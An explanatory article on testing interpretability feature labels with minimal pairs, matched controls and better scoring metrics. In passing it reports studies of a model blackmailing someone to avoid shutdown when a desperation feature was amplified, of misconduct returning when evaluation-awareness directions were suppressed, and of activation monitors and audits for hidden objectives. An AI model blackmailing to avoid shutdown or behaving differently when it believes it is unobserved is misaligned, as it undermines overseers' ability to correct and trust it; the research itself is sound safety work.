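# Validating interpretability feature labels with minimal pairs and matched controls

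## Features, labels and the controlled experiment in language research

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal state, and uses them to predict the next token. These numbers aren't labelled, so much interpretability work consists of finding units in the internal state that respond to something a person can recognise, and describing what they respond to in a few words, such as "plural nouns" or "deception".

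Other people then rely on that short label, sometimes to decide whether a model is safe to release. Whether the label is right has to be tested, and psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long faced a similar problem. They too have to show that a response comes from the property they name and not from another property that tends to occur with it.

### From internal state to feature

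The most obvious unit to study is the neuron, a single number that one of the model's layers computes. Early researchers interpreted neurons directly and soon found some that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

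The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing that folding. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on automatic labelling, gives the standard form. Let *x* be the model's internal state at one token and *f* the much longer list of feature activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

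The first equation is the encoder. For each feature it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (that is all ReLU does). A result of −0.3 becomes an activation of 0; a result of 4.2 stays 4.2. The second equation is the decoder. Each feature has its own fixed direction in the model's internal space, and the decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's activation and adds up the products. The total, *x̂*, should come close to the original *x*. Training minimises

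$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total amount of activation, which drives most features to zero on any given token. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

A *feature* is a unit that researchers read out of a model's internal state, usually one output of an SAE but sometimes a single neuron. Using single neurons is becoming more common again, and Cammarata now argues that the field misread its early examples and that most neurons in current models are interpretable as they are. A feature's *activation* is how strongly it responds at a given token, and the feature *fires* when its activation exceeds some threshold.

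The SAE's training objective does not involve meaning. Each feature comes with only an index number, such as 12,420, and someone has to work out what it responds to.

### How researchers make a label

The usual way to label a feature is to run the model over a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and keep the passages with the highest values, called the *top-activating examples*. A person can read twenty of these and guess what they have in common. But a single SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to read the examples instead, and most later methods are based on that approach.

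EleutherAI, an open research group, described its own version in July 2024. It shows a language model a list of passages in which double angle brackets mark the tokens that activate the feature, and the model writes a short explanation of what the marked tokens share. In one list, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". EleutherAI also tried having the model reason in steps first, picking out striking tokens and then general similarities, but this tended to make the explanations vaguer. The appeal of the approach is its low cost. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older model, would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

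The resulting phrase, called the *label*, is a short description of what a feature responds to. Many papers call it an explanation. Labels often appear on Neuronpedia, a public directory that hosts features from OpenAI, Goodfire, EleutherAI and several academic groups. Neuronpedia also has its own labelling methods. One of them, *np_max-act*, shows the labelling model the token with the highest activation and the 24 tokens around it, about a sentence, and requires a concise answer. A fuller version, *np_max-act-logits*, adds the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

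That addition helps with features whose inputs form no visible pattern. EleutherAI found one in a small model that fired on assorted prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The labelling model could not interpret the passages until it was also given the words the feature promoted, such as "her", "she" and "herself". *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides labelling methods into input-based and output-based ones. Here, "label" means a description of the input side unless otherwise stated.

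Top-activating examples nevertheless remain the main evidence for feature labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* (2025) criticises their use but calls it the common method. In *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues write that explanations of SAE features are superficial because they still depend mostly on outside observation. They instead train a model to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone.

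Two features can have similar top-activating examples and promote similar output words, yet affect the model's answers differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two such features. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, but researchers characterise them in the same way. Both fired on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?", both had top-activating examples about green in computer code, and both promoted green-related output words. Anyone labelling them would have written "green" twice. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The researchers then asked for the hex value of green, the numerical code that web pages use for the colour. With the second feature suppressed, the model gave the code for blue.

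The researchers then assembled ten groups of lookalike features, with only one feature in each group affecting the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing would average 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 with top-activating examples alone, which is close to guessing. The score improved to 0.355 when Claude was also given the words each candidate promotes and the later features it feeds into. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

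### What rests on a label

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early hope for SAEs, a "dream" of listing every feature in a model in terms people understand and so guaranteeing that the model will not deceive anyone. Such a guarantee could be no more reliable than the labels on the list.

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that would be useful in the near or medium term. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Monitors that inspect the internal activations are meant to catch the problems this misses. Another reason is that investigators want to know what a model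 was "thinking" when it misbehaved, and the answer has to be in words.

The same need arises in an audit, where investigators search a model for hidden faults. In Anthropic's *auditing hidden objectives*, one group trained a model with a known defect, and four other teams had to find it without being told what it was. Descriptions of internal units can guide such a search. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions, then used those neurons to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

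Newer tools translate a whole internal state into prose without using a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was under evaluation without saying so. Their training method does not directly reward faithful prose, and they checked the audit findings with independent methods.

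A wrong label can cause both false alarms and missed detections. If a "deception" feature really responds to courtroom vocabulary, a monitor built on it will flag legal thrillers and miss a model lying about a failed software test. A wrong label may also lead an auditor to watch the wrong one of several similar features. Anthropic found several features related to desperation and amplified each of them in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one led the model to blackmail. The others, judging by the later features they fed into, concerned talk about desperation.

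The label given to a direction can also affect how an experiment is interpreted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic put the model through 100 scenarios built to tempt it into misconduct. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers then pushed its internal state away from directions they believed represented this suspicion. Misconduct reappeared, at rates of up to 8 or 9% for some directions and between 0 and 5% for most settings, while pushes along random directions had no such effect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, concludes that the original tests had been measuring evaluation awareness. That is probably right, but one of the directions came from contrasting a sentence that announces a fictional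 scenario with one that announces a real scenario, so it might represent fictionality in general. The random pushes show that not every disturbance brings misconduct back, but they don't show whether that direction represents evaluation awareness or fictionality.

### A reading experiment

Suppose a psycholinguist suspects that people read abstract nouns more slowly than concrete ones. Volunteers read sentences on a screen one word at a time, and a computer records how long they spend on each word. If the experimenter compares *legitimacy*, *contingency* and *inference* with *dog*, *cup* and *chair*, the volunteers will be slower on the abstract words. But those words are also longer and rarer, and people read long or rare words more slowly whatever they mean, so the result does not show whether abstractness slows reading. Length and rarity are *confounds*, properties that vary together with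 the one being tested and could produce the response by themselves.

Some confounds, such as predictability, are less visible. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, notes that people read predictable words faster and skip them more often. "The detective asked about the motive" would therefore give *motive* an unfair advantage in a comparison of reading times, because detectives often ask about motives.

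The remedy is to choose words in pairs. *Motive* and *ladder* both have six letters and two syllables. If a count over a large body of text shows them to be about equally common, *ladder* can serve as a *matched control*: a word (or a longer text) that lacks the property under test but equals its partner on other properties that could affect the response. The experimenter then puts both into a sentence that favours neither:

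- Nobody said anything about the motive until Tuesday.
- Nobody said anything about the ladder until Tuesday.

Two texts that differ only in the property under test form a *minimal pair*. Texts that differ by a noun don't strictly qualify, because swapping the noun also changes the letters, the sound and everything the word brings to mind. Matching controls only for the differences the experimenter thought of. Tests of grammar allow closer pairs. Linzen describes test sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", whose ungrammatical partner differs by one letter, ending in "swim".

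The motive–ladder pair with its sentence is one *item*, or unit of test material. Readers might linger on *motive* because it reminds them of crime novels. That delay would be an *item effect*, a part of the response due to the particular item rather than to abstract nouns as a class. One pair cannot separate an item effect from an effect of abstract nouns in general, so experiments use many items and statistics that treat them as a sample.

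Experiments on neural networks need these precautions at least as much as experiments on people do. English speakers turn "The little boy who is crying is hurt" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. In 2001 Lewis and Elman showed that a small network scored the correct "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" higher than the incorrect "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?". Linzen reports the same result for a far simpler program, which predicts each word only from the word before it and cannot represent sentence structure. "Who is" is much more common in English than "who crying". The two questions therefore differed in the frequency of a two-word sequence as well as in grammaticality, and the difference in frequency was enough to produce the result without any knowledge of sentence structure.

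### Top-activating examples as evidence

To label a feature "deception" is to claim that deception in a text causes the feature to fire. In a reading experiment, the psycholinguist sets a property of the text and measures the response. A labeller works backwards from the response, reading passages that a program selected because the feature fired on them and guessing which property was responsible. These passages have no matched controls, and properties that tend to occur together in ordinary text also occur together in them.

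*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a schematic example. The input is three passages, about the writer's strongest childhood memories, a deep appreciation for the power of science, and the most rewarding aspects of a career. The output is the label "Personal experiences or opinions". That label fits the passages, but "warm, appreciative tone" and "the style of a university application essay" also fit. Each of these is a *rival label*, another description that fits the same top-activating examples.

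Reading more passages does not necessarily help. EleutherAI found that labels written from only the strongest examples are too narrow, and that sampling across the whole range of activations improves them. But some confounded properties almost always occur together in ordinary text, so even a wider sample may not separate them. Linzen gives the example of English verbs, which agree with their subjects. In 95% of cases in Wikipedia, no noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, so a network that merely copied the number of the nearest preceding noun would nearly always be right. Only the rare sentences with several misleading nouns show whether a network is following the subject or a nearby noun. When there were four such nouns, a network that Linzen and colleagues tested in 2016 chose the wrong verb form more than half the time.

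Changing the source of the text can expose a false label too. Henry recalls a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which one neuron seemed to encode a single simple concept, but the pattern did not hold when the researchers checked a different dataset. For the application-essay feature, a bitter childhood memory or a warm tribute in the third person would begin to separate the rival labels, but the top-activating examples may not include either.

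## What present label scores measure and what they miss

A label written from top-activating examples is a guess, so researchers usually test it on passages that weren't used to write it. A language model judge reads the label and the new passages and predicts how the feature will respond to them. The label scores well if the predictions match the real activations. Researchers cite these scores as evidence that their labels are right, but the strength of that evidence depends largely on which passages the judge reads.

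### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In OpenAI's original method, *simulation*, the judge predicts an activation for every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI computed each score on ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random from the model's training text.

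Simulation is expensive because it requires predicting a number for every token. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that simulation would cost $4,700 per million features with a small commercial model, and proposed two tests that cost $125 each.

In *detection*, the judge only decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. EleutherAI uses fifty activating passages, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and twenty random passages on which the feature does not fire. The judge sees a mixture of five at a time and picks the ones it expects to activate the feature. The *detection score* measures how well it does this from the label alone. Because the two groups differ in size, EleutherAI reports *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on non-activating passages, so guessing gives 50%.

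Detection ignores how strongly a feature fires. Suppose a feature responds strongly to boiling water, weakly to warm water and not at all to ice. The correct description, "heated water, the hotter the stronger", picks out the same passages as the incorrect "heated water, the cooler the stronger", so a rule that records only whether the feature fires gives both the same score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) builds 80 artificial features with this ambiguity to compare scoring rules.

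*Fuzzing* tests whether the judge can identify which words activate a feature. EleutherAI puts brackets around some tokens in a passage and asks the judge whether the brackets are in the right place. They mark activating tokens in fifty passages and randomly chosen non-activating tokens in another twenty. All seventy passages activate the feature, so a judge that only recognises the topic should do badly. In theory, this makes fuzzing a stricter test than detection. In EleutherAI's trials, though, the judge failed almost completely to spot the wrongly marked passages, which the team found worrying because random brackets should be easy to reject.

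### What random negatives hide

Gao and colleagues, in work that EleutherAI cites, found a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" would be too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" would be too narrow. *Recall* is the share of activating passages that match the label, and *precision* is the share of matching passages that activate the feature. The broad label has perfect recall but poor precision, and the narrow one has the reverse.

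Random negatives make precision look much better than it is. Take a judge who says yes to 90% of the passages that activate a feature and to 5% of the passages that don't. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 95%, or 92.5%. Now let the feature fire on one passage in 1,000, and give the judge 100,000 passages from ordinary text. A hundred of them activate the feature, and the judge finds 90. Of the other 99,900, it wrongly picks 4,995. So

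$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

and more than 98% of the passages the label picks out leave the feature silent. To be right even half the time, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

Twenty random passages cannot measure a rate that low. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate will get all twenty right about 36% of the time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how labelling choices affect scores, uses ten random negatives per feature, and the same judge would get all ten right about 60% of the time. Some false alarms will come from the judge rather than the label, and the test doesn't separate the two. This may not matter much when comparing two labelling methods over thousands of features, since the errors partly average out, but it matters a great deal when running one labelled feature as a monitor over every conversation a model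 has.

Using more random passages would improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate but would help much less in separating rival labels. In the earlier example, a feature labelled "deception" really responds to courtroom vocabulary. A random passage about football contains neither deception nor a courtroom, so the judge answers correctly with either label. The activating passages may well contain both, in which case they don't separate the labels either. A passage about a lie told over dinner or an honest witness at a trial would separate them, but a random draw will rarely include either. EleutherAI recognised this problem and described random counterexamples as a weak signal for precision.

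### An early audit of OpenAI's labels

Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that high-scoring labels can perform badly on better-chosen text. OpenAI had published GPT-4's labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team sampled 300 of the labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6%. They took each label to mean that the neuron fires on all the text the label describes and on no other text.

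To test the "all", they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To test the "no other", they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. They checked the material by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons didn't fire on about 36% of the sentences that contained what their labels described, a share called the *miss rate*. Recall was 0.50, so the labels covered only half the text on which the neurons fired. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the auditors paired labels with random neurons. The labels were far from arbitrary, but they weren't accurate. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday evenings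 but not on one about Thursdays, and it also fired on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The recall figure is slightly unfair to the labels, because the auditors counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had presented its high-scoring labels as accounts of a neuron's *strongest* activations. Some of the text that the labels didn't cover will have produced only weak activations. This objection doesn't apply to the miss rate, because a neuron that really detected days of the week should have responded to "Thursday".

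OpenAI's simulation scores did not predict which labels would fail. Across the 300 labels, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that leaves little room for a correlation to appear, but within that range a label scoring 0.95 was no more reliable than one scoring 0.82.

Huang and colleagues explain the failure with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is false. Simulation would expose this only if "2001" turned up in one of the five random passages. If a share *p* of passages contains it, the chance of that is

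$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, a test has about a 0.5% chance of including such a passage. Otherwise, the false label can get a perfect score. The auditors' own test avoids this problem by sampling from what the label describes, so that about half the test sentences contain "2001". Psycholinguists choose their test sentences the same way.

Vague labels also score better when the negatives are random. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues quote one about pizza "and related food items", and ask whether it covers all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. A judge doesn't have to answer that question to reject a random negative about printer drivers.

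In the same audit, Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons in the way their labels suggested, since a neuron can respond to years without contributing to any reasoning about years. For this test they changed activations instead of texts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran swaps of this kind on tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They swapped whole groups of neurons at once, choosing each group either at random, by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, or by how closely each neuron's activation followed the relevant words.

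Groups of neurons chosen by label did about as well as random groups on most tasks. Neurons for numbers did better than random, but still far worse than groups chosen by activation. No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task, but this is little evidence about the labels, because the relevant information was spread over hundreds of neurons and one of them could be correctly labelled without controlling the answer. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against them, because it shows that the labels did little to identify useful neurons even though such neurons existed. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect.

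GPT-4 wrote these labels for neurons in a 2019 model, so the error rates provide little evidence about labels written today. The weakness in the scoring method remains, because current detection tests still use random negatives.

### Choosing a better metric

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the formulas that turn a judge's answers into a score. It starts with a neuron that fires on pets and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Four candidate labels score as follows.

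| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" gets a perfect recall score, and "cat" gets a perfect precision score. Only IoU gives "pet" alone the highest score. Researchers measure recall when they show people a feature's top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most common evaluation.

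Two sanity checks are based on the example. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the marks that record where a concept is present, which makes a correct label too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds false marks, which makes the label too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 metrics, five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall failed when used alone, and so did AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives.

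Correlation passes when researchers compute it over a whole dataset but fails on the mixture of top and random passages that OpenAI used for simulation, so the choice of passages matters as well as the formula.

Balanced accuracy can barely penalize an overly broad label when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, and its label covers those passages plus an equal number of others. Precision drops to 50% and IoU to 0.5, but balanced accuracy only drops from 100% to 99.95%, because the extra passages are a tiny share of all the passages that don't activate the feature.

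Oikarinen and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient. They create their narrow and broad labels through random deletions and additions, but a rival label differs from the true one systematically. If every deception in the dataset happens in a courtroom and every courtroom scene involves deception, then "deception" and "courtroom" get the same score on all 18 metrics.

### Looking for close negatives

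The judge needs harder passages called *close negatives*, which resemble the activating texts but do not make the feature fire. EleutherAI tried to find some by collecting passages that activated other features whose decoder directions were similar to that of the feature being tested. Its method didn't properly account for features that fire together, and the team treated the results as preliminary.

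*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) finds negatives by searching for sentences similar to those that activate the feature. These negatives were better at falsifying labels and exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad. The paper also replaces single-phrase labels with structured descriptions, whose separate components suit features with more than one meaning, and uses a tree search to refine each description over several rounds.

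Close negatives would catch some of the errors that random ones miss. If the "deception" feature really responds to courtroom vocabulary, a news story about a fraud that never reached court is a likely close negative. The label covers the story but the feature doesn't fire on it, so the label's score falls. A passage about a trial with no deception would be just as informative, but the feature fires on it, so it can't be a negative and enters the test only if it happens to be among the activating passages. Detection always sorts passages by the feature's response before applying the label, so it doesn't ensure that all four combinations of deception and courtroom vocabulary are present.

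A close negative can still differ from the positive example in length, tone and half its words, so it is not a matched control. If the feature fires on one and not the other, any of those differences might be the reason. This risk is greatest with abstract labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* suggests that SAEs can be more likely to capture simple correlates of reasoning than reasoning itself.

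Some of the same ideas work without a label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a person or a language model five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. The odd one out is drawn from passages that activate other features in the same SAE. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 105 features and were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With passages from the strongest tenth of activations, they were right 78% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores agreed well with theirs (rank correlation 0.83).

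That is good evidence that many features have a recognisable pattern, but not that anyone has described the pattern correctly. A person can pick out the text that doesn't belong with four courtroom dramas by noticing the courtroom, the deception or just the legal jargon, without saying which. Separating the two questions helps to interpret a poor detection score, which could mean either that the feature has no clear pattern or that it has a clear pattern and a bad label.

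### Scores for random features

High scores are less impressive if features from models with random weights get them too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random, so the models had learned nothing about language. The usual SAE quality metrics and automatic explanation scores often failed to distinguish these models from trained ones, across Pythia open research models of various sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

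Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and made three handicapped versions of each SAE:

- In the *frozen decoder*, every feature's direction stays at its random starting value.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.
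- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that decide what each feature responds to stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They then sampled 200 features from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 top-activating passages, and a separate copy took a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random passages. For one common type of SAE, the fully trained version averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues ran this test once per SAE, so the 0.02 gap is too small to interpret.

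The soft-frozen result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the features still had considerable room to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder was free to learn as well. The frozen encoder is a better test of random features, and about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is a large share for features whose preferences were set at random, but it is well short of parity.

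A label that scores well on a random feature can still be accurate. A random direction through a trained model's internal state may line up with text about measurements, in which case "terms related to measurements and quantities" would fairly describe when it fires. Even an untrained network receives different numbers for different words, so an SAE can find a feature in it that fires on one particular word, and a label naming that word would be correct. These baselines undermine the inference from "this label predicts when the feature fires" to "the model has learned this concept and uses it". Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

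They also make small differences between published scores harder to take seriously, as do other audits. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* finds that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the standard suite of SAE tests by repeating them with different random seeds, running them on artificial SAEs with known answers, and checking whether they could tell early training from late. Two of the metrics did badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. The rest were noisier and less able to separate good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed.

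### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), released in November by the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most ambitious recent evaluation. It describes individual neurons of a current open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and supplied much of the evidence for Cammarata's view that neurons are interpretable as they are. AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron. Given a description, a judge could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

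The base-rate problem applies here too, though less severely. Tigges and colleagues find that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Suppose 3% of passages produce such an extreme activation, and the judge makes errors at a rate of 5% on both kinds of passage. Then about 37% of the passages the judge picks out would activate the neuron this strongly. That is twenty times the 1.8% in the earlier example, almost entirely because the neuron fires more often. Neither number measures how well the description would do against a close rival.

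Goodfire's other tests are harder for a description to pass. In its version of simulation, the researchers first disable a neuron and measure how much worse the model performs. They then fill in the values that a judge predicts, token by token, from the description. During strong activations, this restored 73% of the lost performance that could be restored. Getting the topic roughly right isn't enough to score well, because the description has to yield the right strength at the right token, and errors are weighted by how much they affect the model. A wrong label would still pass if the property it describes always occurs together with the right one. The result also covers only the neuron's strong activations, so it provides little evidence about false alarms elsewhere.

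Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new text, and some of it made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Writing text from a description reverses the usual procedure and is closer to a controlled experiment. EleutherAI had a model write ten passages from each label, and for a significant fraction of labels the passages failed to activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. Passages written from that description didn't activate it at all. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports a related weakness, that many apparently interpretable features often fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them.

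A description that can produce record activations contains real information about the neuron, but it may still misidentify what the neuron responds to. Asked for a text full of deception, a model may well write about perjury, with a judge, a jury and an oath, and this text would strongly activate a courtroom neuron. Distinguishing a deception neuron from a courtroom neuron requires a second text with the same courtroom but no lie.

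### One label for many features

All of these scores concern one feature at a time. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, uses the term *descriptive collision* for cases where a label is accurate for a feature but fails to identify it because it is just as accurate for others. Anthropic's two "green" features, only one of which affected the model's answer about grass, are a small example.

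McCann reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Identifying one of the 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average and leaves 2.85, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven features.

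Detection scoring can't distinguish between two features that fire on the same test passages and have the same label. Both get the same score, which may be excellent.

The 101 labels are not necessarily wrong. The "plural nouns" features are spread over two models, 18 layers and four kinds of component. A language model passes information from layer to layer, so we would expect plurality to be represented repeatedly, and a similar feature in Gemma does not make the label on a Pythia feature less accurate. McCann accepts that some repetition may be harmless for this reason. The corpus is also narrow. Its fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, and a random sample of features would presumably share labels less often. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared even more often than these, but has not measured this.

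Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 46 repeat within a single layer, which is harder to excuse. Ten features in the same part of the same model are all called "she". The experts' notes show what their short labels left out. Various "plural nouns" features were mainly active in algebra, in scientific text or in the objects of prepositions, and one expert added "not sure if spurious". Across the corpus, 70 features had notes, and in 39 of those notes the experts hedged the label with words such as "mostly" or "except", so they knew that the short description was incomplete.

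McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to measure the problem. For a feature *f* with label *E*, it first finds the *k* features that most often fire on the same passages as *f*, a set written *D(f)*. For each neighbour *g*, it draws pairs of passages: *t*⁺ activates *f* but not *g*, and *t*⁻ activates *g* but not *f*. A judge *J* sees only the label of *f* and rates how likely each passage is to activate the feature. The score is how often it rates *t*⁺ higher, averaged over the neighbours:

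$$S_{\mathrm{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\,\big]$$

If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the judge can only guess, so the score is about 0.5. If *f* responds more strongly to plural nouns in algebra, then "plural nouns in algebra" should score higher. McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the procedure takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. The paper describes the procedure but reports no results.

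McCann's less computationally demanding alternative divides a feature's detection score by the number of features that share its label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This penalises an accurate label because another model has a similar feature, and a labeller could escape the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural". The discrimination score is much better because it uses passages rather than the wording of labels, and its negatives are close by construction. It would also need some care with layers, since the nearest neighbour of a plural-noun feature may be the plural-noun feature one layer up, and the few passages on which they disagree might reflect only slightly different firing thresholds. Restricting the neighbours to the same layer would remove most of those cases and keep the ten features called "she".

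## Turning a label into predictions and minimal pairs

Detection scores and McCann's discrimination score both depend on which passages a corpus contains. An experimenter can instead write passages for which two labels lead to different predictions, but must first decide what each label means.

### Statements that can fail

The label "deception" could mean that a feature fires when a text reports a lie, when the text itself is meant to mislead, as in a phishing email, or when the language model is about to write something false on purpose. To catch a lying model, a team needs a feature that tracks the model's own lies. Top-activating examples can't show that a feature does this, because they come from text that people wrote.

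Suppose the experimenter settles on the narrow reading "someone in the text says something they know to be untrue". The label then makes four predictions:

- The feature fires on a passage in which someone knowingly says something untrue, even if the passage has no word for lying in it.
- It stays silent when everyone tells the truth, even if the passage mentions lies, fraud or perjury.
- Changing the names, the setting or the tense leaves the activation roughly where it was.
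- The response begins at the token where the untruth becomes apparent.

The prediction about timing is testable because, in a typical language model, a feature's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Mara broke the vase. She said the cat did it", nothing is untrue before "cat", so a feature that already fires at "broke" is responding to something other than the untruth.

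Psycholinguists often write such predictions as inequalities between conditions. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) does this for 34 sets of test sentences, most with 20 to 30 items. It measures *surprisal*, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives a word, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. One example is "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". People first take *kicked* as the main verb and then stumble at *found*. Replacing *kicked* with *forgotten* or *who was kicked* prevents the misreading.

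Crossing the two changes gives four versions of the sentence. Hu and colleagues predicted that *forgotten* would lower the surprisal at *found*, that "who was" would lower it too, and that *forgotten* would lower it less when "who was" had already removed the ambiguity. A model passes the item only if all three predictions hold. Requiring several predictions to hold at once makes lucky passes rarer, so random guessing succeeds on about 25% of their items overall, compared with 50% for a single comparison.

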